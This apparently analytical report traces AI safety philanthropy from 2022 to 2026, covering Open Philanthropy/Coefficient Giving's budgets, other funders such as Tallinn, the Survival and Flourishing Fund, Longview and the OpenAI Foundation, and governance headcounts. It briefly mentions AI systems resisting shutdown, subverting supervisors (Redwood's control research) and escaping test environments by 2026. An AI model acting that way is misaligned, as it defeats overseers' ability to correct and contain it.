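One reason was the fall in the donors' assets. Open Philanthropy sets a bar for how much good per dollar a grant must be expected to do, and raises it when money is short. It believes that global health projects cluster close to the bar, while some catastrophic-risk projects are far above it and others far below. Suppose a hundred health projects all score between 9 and 11, and a hundred AI projects are spread evenly from 1 to 100. If the bar rises from 8 to 12, every health project fails, but only about four of the AI projects that used to pass do. A poorer funder with these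 beliefs would cut health first, so a crash in the donors' wealth can increase AI's share of the budget even if nobody's view of AI changes.

Another consideration was the FTX Future Fund, a large new donor in the same fields. It collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to give away tens of billions of dollars. The collapse more than halved the future funding that Open Philanthropy expected for the field.

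By default, the funder assumes that the good done in a field is proportional to log F, where F is the total spent on it, so the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/F. If expected funding drops from, say, $40 billion to $18 billion, an extra dollar becomes about 2.2 times as valuable. This argument for spending more on AI would have been just as strong if AI progress had stalled.

The last consideration was the surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT. Governments were writing laws and setting up AI safety institutes, which made useful policy work easier, and few other philanthropists had put money in. Expectations did play some part here. Berger wrote that continued rapid advances had led him personally to expect more transformative outcomes, although some colleagues had assumed a high probability of such breakthroughs all along. He had changed his view of how large the effects would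 be, but he gave no date or speed.

Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for catastrophic-risk grants after the FTX collapse, partly to avoid the extravagance of the preceding period. After the review, it compromised by keeping the higher bar while aiming to roughly double spending on these risks "over the next few years", provided it could find enough grants that met the bar. It estimated that the stock of such grants had been growing by about 50% a year, fast enough to double in about 20 months, but it saw early signs of a slowdown.

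A grant for Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, shows how strongly expected funding affected Open Philanthropy's bar for grants. Open Philanthropy agreed to help buy the building while FTX was making huge commitments and money looked plentiful. After FTX collapsed, the grant would not have met the new bar, and the funder asked the owner to sell.

Berger wrote in March 2024 that spending on catastrophic risks therefore "hasn't increased much yet" and that the 2023 expansion was "more about staffing than funding". The portfolio's programme staff had only doubled since 2019 while its grants grew sevenfold, so each employee was handling more than three and a half times as much money. Open Philanthropy launched a hiring round for the catastrophic-risk teams in autumn 2023 and expected to hire ten to fifteen people.

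Davidson published his model of takeoff speeds in the same year. Berger lists it among staff publications in both reviews but doesn't mention it when discussing how to divide the money. Grantmakers at Open Philanthropy may still have used it in decisions they never described in public. But Berger explained the reasons for the new allocation at length, including several that embarrassed the organization, so he would probably have mentioned a takeoff argument if it had been important to the decision.

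### 2024: "too slow"

In 2024 Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research, though it later put the figure at $46 million. About $25 million went to better benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic soon used some of these benchmarks to test whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with creating a pandemic. Forecasters also use agent benchmarks to judge how close AI is to automating research, so this was perhaps the spending most closely connected to takeoff. Open Philanthropy justified it by the dangers the tests could detect.

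Berger said in March 2025 that the rate of spending had been "too slow" and the funder was "now playing catchup". Berger blamed slow senior hiring and disappointing results from earlier grants, but admitted that the funder had been slow to notice how AI progress was changing what technical research could achieve.

Open Philanthropy had serious trouble hiring grantmakers. Cotra managed the technical safety grants until 2024, when she decided to concentrate on tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility of transformative AI within a few years. Open Philanthropy looked for a senior outsider with long technical experience, failed to find one, and gave the portfolio to Peter Favaloro late in the year. In a forum comment, Favaloro agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical spending, but also said that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found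 surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

Cotra, who had done the most to shorten the organization's published timelines, was in charge of the technical safety budget for part of the period when spending was too slow. She evidently took the shorter timelines seriously enough to change jobs over them, but the rest of the organization had too few staff to make more grants and little confidence that more grants would work. Staffing was also a problem in information security, which includes preventing the theft of AI models. Open Philanthropy had recognized its importance early, but for years no one on its staff was clearly responsible for it.

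Berger's point about changing returns became the main argument for the increase that followed. Safety researchers had long predicted that advanced AI might resist being switched off or exploit gaps in human supervision. With the weak models of 2018, they could mostly argue about this in theory. By 2024 they could run experiments in which a model did something similar, then test a countermeasure and try again. Expecting models to be good enough for such experiments soon is a reason to fund research, even for someone who thinks transformative AI is thirty years away.

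In 2024, if the funder's figures are comparable, about $122 million of its $168 million in AI spending paid for security and for fieldbuilding, which means training programmes, courses and career support for people entering the field. The best-known fieldbuilding example is MATS, a mentorship programme for new safety researchers. It began as a side project by Stanford students, and Open Philanthropy first supported it in 2019 with $250,000. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and by its own account more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Grants like this take years to produce results, so they suit long timelines. MATS had that time, and its graduates were available when the funder wanted to spend faster.

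### 2025: technical safety more than triples

Early in 2025, Favaloro's team opened a call for proposals on a list of research directions, with at least $40 million to give out over the next few months "and potentially significantly more". The funder simplified its approval process for this call. By the end of the year, it had made more than 200 technical safety grants totaling $157 million. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found 184 grants for 2025 in the public record across the funder's whole AI fund, fewer than the technical safety team alone made.

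The table sets out the figures that Coefficient Giving has published, in millions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 46 | 157 | 241% | – |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 | 109% | Over 1,000 expected |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | 117% | Over 150 by September |

Technical safety rose from 27% of the funder's wider AI spending in 2024 to 45% in 2025, and accounted for about three-fifths of the growth in that spending. The rest of the wider AI spending grew by about 59%.

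These shares come from two Coefficient Giving series that may have been compiled differently. The technical figures are from Berger's March 2026 letter, and the wider ones are from a post that September. The letter reports "giving" to technical safety, while the post reports "committed" funds. It is also unclear whether the wider total includes every grant in the narrower one, or how it treats AI governance, which the post's description of the total does not mention. The shift toward technical work is large enough that moderate mismatches between the series would not erase it. For the share to have stayed at 27%, the comparable figure for technical safety in 2025 would have to be about $96 million, which is $61 million less than the letter's figure and a large amount to have miscategorized.

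A low starting point explains some of the 241% growth. One reader of the outside funding overview had projected from past grants that Open Philanthropy would spend $80 million on AI safety in 2024. The technical total for 2025 would be double that projection, and the rest of the growth would be recovery from a year when the funder was short of staff.

The donors' wealth also explains some of the increase. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) put Good Ventures' available assets in December 2025 at roughly 50% above their level at the end of 2023. If the assets at the end of 2021 are set to 100, this and the earlier figures suggest that they fell to 50 a year later, then rose to about 75 around the beginning of 2024 and 112 in late 2025, only a little above their level before the crash. Total giving across all causes grew by just over 50% in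 2025, about as much as the assets had grown in two years, while AI safety grants grew by 109% and technical safety grants by far more. Wealth might account for an increase of about 50% in AI safety grants, but the rest needs an explanation specific to AI.

Coefficient Giving's reason was that research had become easier to do. In the March 2026 letter, Berger wrote that the organization saw in early 2025 that better AI was making safety experiments more tractable. Progress was now limited by a lack of money and people rather than a lack of useful research approaches, and the funder could supply money. This explanation fits the shift in shares better than shorter timelines do. Shorter timelines would also have favoured security work, and would not by themselves explain why the funder had lost its doubts about technical grants.

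The order of events supports the same conclusion. The main arguments for a faster takeoff that year came too late to have prompted the call for proposals, which was open by the beginning of March 2025. Eth and Davidson published their analysis of a software intelligence explosion that same month, and *AI 2027* appeared in April. The grantmakers could still have read them while choosing among applications. Over the summer, several forecasters moved their dates later. Annual totals can't show whether grantmaking slowed in response, but it hadn't stopped by November, when Redwood Research received $36 million, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

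### 2026: from a cautious letter to $352 million in a month

In the March 2026 letter that included his admission about short timelines, Berger also warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026", though he hoped it would. Grantmakers had limited time, which they could use to make larger grants to existing organizations or to help create new ones. Helping to create organizations takes far more work per dollar at first and brings results later. If the two conflicted, Coefficient Giving would put longer-term growth first, and Berger mentioned 2027 and 2028 as the years when new organizations could grow substantially.

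That order of priorities would be odd for a funder that expected transformative AI within two or three years, but it makes more sense for one that gives short timelines more weight than before and still sees a good chance that transformative AI won't arrive before the 2030s. Berger described the AI portfolio as a diversified set of bets on work that looks good across many possible futures. A portfolio chosen this way will change less than its managers' forecasts do, even when they have sincerely changed their minds.

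Six months later the plan had changed. Coefficient Giving reported in September that it was on track to commit more than $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding during 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2025. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. If the 2026 total comes to $1 billion, the other eleven months will have averaged about $59 million each.

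The post's author, who leads the AI and biosecurity work, gave shorter timelines as the first reason and an expected wave of new donors as the second. The author's timelines had shortened because of rapid progress in AI capabilities, the spread of AI agents that write software, the revenue growth of the leading AI companies and the experience of using AI every day. Software-writing agents are the most direct evidence about takeoff speed, since a takeoff driven by software depends on how much of the research AI can do. The author used them only to argue that transformative AI may come sooner, and added that most of the organization's work is worth doing even if it comes late.

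Forecasts changed somewhat between March and August, but hardly enough to explain the reversal from a possibly flat year to a threefold increase. By March, Berger had already accepted that fast progress was likely. The AI Futures Project brought its dates forward in April, but in August it moved them only slightly, and its modelled takeoff became slower. The striking measurements of faster AI research came in the autumn, after the August commitments.

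Expectations about money changed much more. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), published in July, explains why the funder sped up its giving across all causes. "The most important factor" was that it expected more money in future from Good Ventures and others, and those expectations had "shifted a lot in just a few months". Rapid advances in AI were "a secondary factor", followed by Good Ventures' long-standing preference for spending faster. The large August commitments came within weeks of this announcement.

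This ranking covers all of the organization's giving, and timelines could well have mattered more for AI grants than for malaria nets. The September post lists timelines before money but doesn't state which mattered more. Practical changes also helped, as staff spent part of the spring working out how to approve grants faster, which eased the limit on grantmakers' time that Berger had worried about in March.

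### What the money bought

The funder's biggest grants of 2026 were far larger than any it had made for AI safety before. It has made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of more than $20 million this year. The largest, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that aims to scale up rigorous alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The grant is more than the technical safety team's total for 2025. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI's renewal is worth $68 million over three years.

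The three grants total about $298 million, or nearly a third of the $1 billion, but this overstates the increase in what grantees will spend in 2026. Redwood's grant is over $35 million a year. Epoch's three-year renewal averages about $22.7 million a year and is more than double its support for the previous four years, which therefore averaged less than $8.5 million a year. Epoch's annual support has grown at least 2.7-fold, in line with its plan to roughly triple its capacity. That is a large expansion for one organization but a small part of the increase in the funder's headline total.

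Some of the money also pays more for the same kind of work. Coefficient Giving has been urging grantees to budget for more computing power and for higher salaries, since grantees compete for researchers with AI companies that can pay millions of dollars a year. Higher salaries can increase a grant without adding staff, while more computing power allows larger experiments. The published totals do not separate salaries from computing, but the amount of research has probably grown more slowly than the spending.

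Coefficient Giving's choice of grantees suggests that it has both fast and slow takeoffs in mind, though its stated reasons for the grants are the grantees' records and its confidence in their leaders. Redwood is known for its research on AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work safely out of an AI system that might be trying to subvert its supervisors. Control methods would matter most when companies rely on AI to do their research without fully trusting it, which is roughly the beginning of a takeoff. Epoch's data on AI progress could help people notice that a takeoff had begun. Resolution's research might take years to produce results, as might an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, which the funder backed with an initial $10 million.

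### The same surge in global health

Global health charities offer a comparison because Coefficient Giving funds them with money from the same donors, but AI agents have not made malaria seem more dangerous. In 2023 the funder cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations to about $100 million a year. In December 2025 it promised $175 million for 2026, and in July 2026 it raised that to $1 billion. That is ten times its annual support over the previous three years, a steeper increase than for AI safety.

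The July announcement called the increase a one-off surge, as did Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) in September, but a second surge followed by the end of November. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, attributed the second surge primarily to Moskovitz and Tuna's wish to give their money away faster, which the July announcement had ranked third among the reasons for the first.

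The comparison suggests that much of the AI increase in 2026 would have happened even if timelines had not changed since 2024, because a funder that wants to spend much more and already sees AI safety as one of its most important causes would spend more on it. But GiveWell can direct an extra billion dollars with little extra work for Coefficient Giving's staff, whereas AI safety grants need scarce specialists to assess them. An AI programme that nearly triples despite this shortage is getting unusual effort as well as a share of the extra money.

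Global health is also an imperfect comparison, because expectations about AI affect it too. In its July announcement, Coefficient Giving reasoned that transformative AI, if managed safely, could make the world so much richer that far fewer people would need global health aid. Money held back until then would do less good, so shorter timelines are a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner. According to the announcement, Berger and Otis Reid, who runs the global health work, have different timelines. Some of the billion dollars for GiveWell may therefore be a response to AI forecasts. If so, subtracting the global health trend from the AI trend would remove part of the effect of those forecasts.

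Wealth and forecasts are also hard to separate because the funder's money seems to depend partly on the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz's fortune depends heavily on that value, though he gives no figures. Much of the new money that Coefficient Giving expects also depends on it. Anthropic has since listed its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports. The March letter helps separate wealth from forecasts. By then, Berger had already changed his mind about the pace of AI, but the funder's expectations of future money had not yet jumped, and he was still warning that AI giving might not rise much.

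## Did other funders move in the same direction?

Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of the AI safety money in the funder bulletin's count for 2025, or about 70% using its own lower total. Its AI giving grew by $183 million that year, more than the $154 million that all the other listed funders gave combined. The field's total therefore mostly reflects one organization's decisions.

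The other funders are a useful check for that reason. They could read the same forecasts but had different donors and amounts of money. The table gives the bulletin's figures for the main ones, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | The funder's own statement |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Six months' growth in a total on its website, doubled |
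| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A guess from $130 million granted so far and a $1 billion plan for all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | An early plan for $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | A guess |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About 3 | – | No recent payout report |

The forecast for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is already out of date, because the fund has since announced $63.64 million for its main 2026 round alone, up from its own estimate of $14–28 million. With that correction, all the listed funders together would give about $1.8 billion in 2026, and Coefficient Giving's share would fall to about 55%. The other funders' combined giving would grow roughly fivefold, but about four-fifths of that growth would come from Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, whose figures are extrapolations.

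### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund, financed by FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, grew faster than any of these in 2022. It opened in late February. *Announcing the Future Fund* described its purpose as backing ambitious projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and its grants covered pandemics, economic growth and space governance as well as AI. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which about $20 million went to AI. At that pace, it would have given at least $60 million to AI in a full year, more than the $46 million in the outside count of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for 2023.

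AI's share of the fund's money depended heavily on who chose the grants. The fund gave more than 100 outside people, whom it called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to hand out as they saw fit. They put about 35% of their money into AI. AI received about 19% of the money from the fund's open call, which drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and about 7% of the money granted by the fund's own staff, who had the largest budget.

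The fund's stated priority for the year was to test new ways of giving money away at scale. It opened six months before Cotra's revised forecast of August 2022, so the forecast cannot explain the pace of its grants. An outside estimate puts its AI grants at about $32 million by August, though some of that money may never have reached grantees. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, the fund closed, and many grantees had to return money they had received after 11 August. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy, so the field lost one of its largest donors just as expectations about AI began to change quickly. The loss led Open Philanthropy to raise its bar for grants.

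### Jaan Tallinn's money

Tallinn has funded AI safety for longer than almost any other private donor, and mostly in public, so his record is the best for comparing giving with forecasts over several years. The table combines round totals from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its later announcements with Tallinn's yearly accounts of his own giving. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

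| Year | Fund's grant rounds | Tallinn's total grants | Tallinn's pledged minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5.4 | – | – |
| 2021 | 19.4 | 22 | 14.4 |
| 2022 | 18.1 | – | – |
| 2023 | 42.3 | 44 | 23.8 |
| 2024 | 24.0 | 51 | 42 |
| 2025 | 34.3 | – | No pledge |
| 2026 | 63.6 (main round) | – | No pledge |

The first two columns don't match because Tallinn also gives outside the rounds and pays some grants late. The 2023 rounds include $9.6 million distributed by Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme.

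The pledge in the last column comes from *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (Tallinn, 2020), which committed him to donate a minimum amount in each of the next five years. The minimum was 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. In 2024 that price was $2,100, so he had to donate at least $42 million. The formula did not depend on AI forecasts, and his minimum almost tripled between 2021 and 2024 because ether became more expensive.

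Tallinn could still give more than he had promised, and he did in every year with published figures. He exceeded his minimum by about half in 2021 (Tallinn, 2022, *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*) and by about a fifth in 2024. The largest margin was in 2023, when he gave $44 million against a minimum of $23.8 million (Tallinn, 2024, *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*). The extra $20 million, given in the year after ChatGPT's release, could reflect a belief that AI was arriving sooner or a wish to support good projects left without funding by the FTX collapse. The accounts don't show which of these motivated him.

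Tallinn has explained elsewhere that his policy is roughly to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He notes that his giving rises and falls with his net worth, and that his money is needed more in worlds where AI progresses faster. Fast progress should also make his investments more valuable, giving him more to donate in those worlds. But he concedes that shares in private companies are hard to sell, so much of the money may still be locked up if AI arrives very soon. An outside estimate puts his fortune at about $900 million, which would take almost 18 years to give away at the 2024 rate of $51 million a year. That would be a strange schedule for someone who expected a takeoff in 2027, but the difficulty of selling his shares makes it less strange.

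By April 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund was short of money, at least from applicants' point of view. Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, called it "ridiculously contested" and offered applicants a new option in which he would match donations they raised from others. That year the fund recommended $34.33 million, well above its estimate of $10–20 million. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that about $9.7 million of this depended on recipients finding matching donors, so about $25 million did not depend on matching. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about 86% of the total went to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

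The near-doubling of the 2026 round seems to have had little to do with Tallinn and to have come mostly from Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, who joined him. The contributions on the fund's list of grants add up to about $29 million from Moskovitz and about $34 million from Tallinn, of which $9 million is again in matching pledges. Tallinn's amount is almost exactly the same as in 2025. His total for the year could still be higher, because he says about half of his giving did not appear on the fund's list.

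The second-best-documented funder in the field kept its main round level between 2025 and 2026, and the growth came from Moskovitz, the donor behind Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving counts the $29 million in its own total, but either way, Moskovitz's share of the field is larger than Coefficient Giving's share suggests. He is also one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to give about $20 million in 2026.

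### What Tallinn wanted to pay for

The fund's independent assessors choose the grants, and Tallinn decides how far to defer to each of them, guided by his published priorities. These include several ways to restrain AI: certificates for data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling rules, committees with a veto and off-switches. They also include constructive projects, such as safety specifications for AI, AI that improves human intelligence and controls built into chips. In 2024 the fund ran a separate $4.1 million round for the chip controls.

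Speed limits and off-switches relate more directly to takeoff speed than almost anything in Coefficient Giving's stated reasons, since someone who expected a slow takeoff would have less use for them. Tallinn's list is a fair sign of what he worries about, but it is poor evidence that he changed his mind, because he didn't update it for more than a year and then agreed that it badly needed an update.

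Some of the grants suggest a move in the same direction. The largest recommendation in the 2025 round, about $2 million including a matching pledge, went to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In 2026 it got $1.3 million, all from Tallinn. The campaign group PauseAI Global got about $1 million from him and $480,000 from Moskovitz that year. These sums are small compared with the whole round, but they went to groups whose central claim is that AI is moving too fast.

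The Survival and Flourishing Fund's other changes in 2026 are harder to reconcile with a short timeline. It planned new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each worth an estimated $2–4 million. The self-enhancement round has an AI rationale, since its organizers hope that more capable people could keep pace with machines, but that would take a long time to work. The organizers of the climate round describe AI's present effect on the environment as tiny and expect larger effects over "the coming decades". A donor convinced that takeoff was a year away would probably not open a climate programme, although $4 million is a small enough sum that Tallinn could have funded one for reasons unrelated to any forecast.

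Most recently, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's sister company is offering a prize of $5–20 million, with at least $5 million from Tallinn, to whoever sets up inspections in which frontier AI companies check one another's security before releasing a model. The inspections would look for leaks and for models escaping their test environments, which had happened by the summer of 2026, so the prize is a response to events as much as to predictions.

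### A small fund that ran short

The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants that larger funders consider too small. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's, and typically paid for one person to retrain or do research for some months. The fund gave $6.67 million in 2023, about two-thirds of it for AI safety, and planned to give $8.4 million in 2024. The bulletin's best guess is that it now gives about $3 million a year. If that is right, its giving has fallen by more than half since 2023, while many forecasters have come to expect transformative AI much sooner.

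*Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) reports that the fund's managers had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared their bar, because they were unsure of their future income. The fund depended on other funders, including Open Philanthropy, which provided about 40% of its money in 2022 and $3.1 million in 2023. According to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, the two then set out to become more independent of each other. The fund is now in what it calls a transitional period and warns applicants of delays.

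This could still fit the idea that funding follows forecasts, because a donor who expects short timelines would rather fund an established research group than wait for a beginner to retrain. But Coefficient Giving paid for large training programmes throughout, and nobody involved seems to have given short timelines as the reason.

### New money in 2026

Longview Philanthropy recommends most of its grants to the donors it advises, so its total depends on which donors it has. Its 2025 total was more than twice the 2024 figure, according to a member of its staff. The total on its website then rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The bulletin doubles that $177 million increase to estimate the year's total. A single large donor could account for much of the first half, in which case the doubling is wrong. Even if Longview had directed nothing after June, it would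 have almost tripled its giving.

Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that began in 2019 under another name, works on preventing misuse of AI, on the welfare of AI systems and on cooperation between advanced ones. It expects to give $100 million in 2026, according to its job advertisement, up from about $30 million. It also gives to animal welfare and to projects on reasoning and democracy, so its AI safety funding may be well below $100 million.

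Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, made 27 grants totaling $10 million for foundational AI safety research in 2025, mostly at universities, and may have doubled that in 2026. The rest of its AI work is meant to make AI more useful or more capable. Academic grants fit an expectation of slow takeoff better than fast takeoff, though the foundation may not have a view on takeoff.

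The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the largest newcomer. It made no AI safety grants in 2025. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 across all causes. The bulletin's $250 million for AI safety is the foundation's share for "AI resilience", which also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on young people. The figure should therefore be lower under the definition of AI safety used here, perhaps by a lot.

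By the bulletin's count, the foundation has two people on this work, which would mean $125 million per person. Coefficient Giving has 70, or about $14 million per person. The foundation's money evidently arrived well before its staff. A funder that had been building up for a takeoff it expected would more likely have hired first.

TNW also warns that much of the new philanthropy will come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems the grantees examine. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and staff at roughly $370 billion, which would yield about $37 billion a year if the owners gave away a tenth annually. A fall in AI share prices would cut the budget for checking AI companies, even if their systems were no less dangerous.

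### Governments

Public money arrived in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. In April of that year the British government announced £100 million, about $125 million, for a taskforce on the most capable AI models, which became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute. That was more than the roughly $80 million that Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave to AI safety in 2023, by the outside count, though the government did not have to spend it in a single year. Relatively little has gone to outside researchers. The government later announced £8.5 million in grants for systemic AI safety, the study of how AI affects the institutions and services that use it.

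The taskforce's job was to inform people about the risks, coordinate with other countries and help with regulation. In the United States, the National Science Foundation promised $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The foundation justified the funding on the grounds that engineers test AI systems on fixed datasets and then use them in unfamiliar conditions. That is a good reason to fund research on self-driving cars, for example, and it would be equally good if AI never reached human level.

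Neither government needed a view of takeoff speed to do this, and the timing suggests that public alarm about ChatGPT mattered more. Money has also not been enough to keep the institutes staffed. Berger told the news site Semafor, according to TNW, that both the British and American institutes had struggled to retain people.

### When forecasts and fortunes moved apart

In 2022 AI forecasts moved earlier while donors got poorer, so the year helps to separate the effects of forecasts and wealth. Cotra published her revised dates in August, during a crash in technology shares and cryptocurrencies. By the end of the year Open Philanthropy had paused new commitments and the Future Fund had closed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds fell from $19.4 million to $18.1 million, and by the next spring the Long-Term Future Fund was holding back grants it wanted to make. If forecasts had been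 the stronger influence, at least one of the four should have sped up its grantmaking.

The recovery is less clear-cut. Tallinn's generous giving in 2023 is the most plausible example of a smaller funder responding to changed expectations, and he has said in general terms that faster AI progress makes his money more useful. Since then, Longview, Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation have grown very quickly, while Tallinn's part of the main round has stayed level and the Long-Term Future Fund has probably shrunk. All of these funders had access to forecasts, but the ones that grew were those with new donors or valuable shares.

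Tallinn's flat giving may still have followed his expectations. He was worried about advanced AI long before 2022, so the forecasts that startled other people may have barely changed his views, leaving him no reason to change his giving. This explanation doesn't fit the OpenAI Foundation, which went from nothing to a planned nine-figure programme in a year, after it had acquired the means to pay for one.

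## Did money and staff shift toward governance?

Funders who feared a fast takeoff could have given more money to governance or less, so growth in governance work is weak evidence of what they expected. It is more useful to know how much the work grew, who paid for it and what reasons they gave.

### Two headcounts

Stephen McAleese compiled headcounts of the AI safety field in 2022 and 2025. Between the two, his count rose from about 300 to 600 FTEs in technical research and from about 100 to 500 in non-technical work, which covers governance, policy, advocacy and some forecasting. Taken at face value, the non-technical share rose from 25% to 45% in three years, with technical staff growing by 26% a year and non-technical staff by 71%.

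However, the two counts use different lists and methods. In 2025 McAleese searched for organizations with Google and an AI research tool, and the longer list included groups that had existed for years. The 2022 count assumed that an organization began with one person and grew steadily, while the 2025 count used each organization's present staff for every year. One reader noticed that these changes raised the estimate of technical researchers in 2016 from under 50 to over 100.

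The newer data allow a fairer comparison because they can be used to estimate 2022 staffing by the same method as 2025. They show technical staff growing by about 21% a year and non-technical staff by 30%. Projecting the 2025 figures back three years at those rates gives about 339 technical FTEs (600 ÷ 1.21³) and 228 non-technical FTEs (500 ÷ 1.30³) in 2022.

| | Technical | Non-technical | Non-technical share |
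|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as McAleese counted then | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| 2022, worked back from 2025 | 339 | 228 | 40% |
| 2025 | 600 | 500 | 45% |

The share then rises by five percentage points instead of twenty, so recounting may explain about three-quarters of the apparent shift.

Even 30% a year may be too high for the period since 2022, because it is a 15-year average. One published version of the list has 45 non-technical organizations with 489 FTEs. Organizations that already existed at the end of 2022 account for 294 of those FTEs, which implies growth of about 18% a year since then and a non-technical share of about 43% in 2022.

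The newer method also has an error in the other direction, because it misses hiring by existing organizations. It gives the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research and training organization, 40 FTEs in every year since 2018, although GovAI had only about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024. If governance groups generally expanded faster than technical ones, the real shift was larger than five points. But the method misses growth in technical groups too, giving Anthropic 40 technical FTEs in every year since 2021.

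Google Scholar offers a rough outside check. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers listing AI governance as an interest there, and by 2025 there were more than 300. Some had probably worked on the subject for years and adopted the label when it became popular. But relabelling alone can't easily explain an almost sevenfold rise, so governance research probably grew quickly, even if its share of the field grew much less than the raw counts suggest.

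### What the counts miss

McAleese agreed with a critic that the figures count people at AI safety organizations. They leave out academics who work on safety without calling it that, and probably many Chinese groups. The critic, who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, estimated that the center had 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, while the list gave it 10.

The governance count has errors in both directions. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed FTEs worked on questions specific to transformative AI. The version with 45 organizations includes policy staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic. It also omits the Institute for Law & AI, whose core team grew from 20 to 28 people in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

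Counting whole organizations also misses people who change subject without changing employer. McAleese lists Palisade Research as a technical group with six full-time-equivalent staff, but in mid-2026 Palisade was advertising for a congressional policy lead and other policy staff in Washington on the Effective Altruism website's job board. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's turn to policy appears in the count only because McAleese closed its technical entry in 2024 and opened a new one under advocacy.

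### Who employs the new governance staff

Judging by the opening dates in the list, the growth came from new organizations. Twenty of the 45 non-technical organizations opened in 2023 or later, and they have 195 FTEs. Of these, 85 work for three taxpayer-funded bodies: 50 at the European AI Office, 25 at Britain's AI Security Institute and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Without these bodies and the British institute's 50 technical staff, the non-technical share is in the low forties in both 2022 and 2025. This suggests that most of the small shift that remains after correcting for the recount came from governments opening AI offices. As before, the calculation cannot detect hiring at older charities.

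Advocacy groups grew from 33 to 79 FTEs, accounting for 46 of the other 110 new FTEs. Advocacy was one of the fastest-growing kinds of non-technical work, and it is the easiest to connect with fear of a fast takeoff, since a group that wants AI development to pause presumably thinks there is little time to adapt. But the two largest groups, PauseAI and ControlAI, both started in 2023, when ChatGPT put AI in the news. That would have made it easier to recruit campaigners whatever anyone thought about takeoff speed.

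### Governance grants before and after the forecasts changed

Open Philanthropy made a very large governance grant a year before it published a detailed forecast, Cotra's biological anchors report. In 2019 it gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that studies AI and national security for American policymakers.

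The reasoning behind another early grant also fits long timelines. Open Philanthropy gave the Wilson Center in Washington $400,000 over two years for seminars on AI policy. According to the grant note, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series*, the seminars could help find influential experts and give them a larger role, which was a key part of the funder's strategy on AI policy. This kind of grant has its effect when those experts reach senior posts, often years later.

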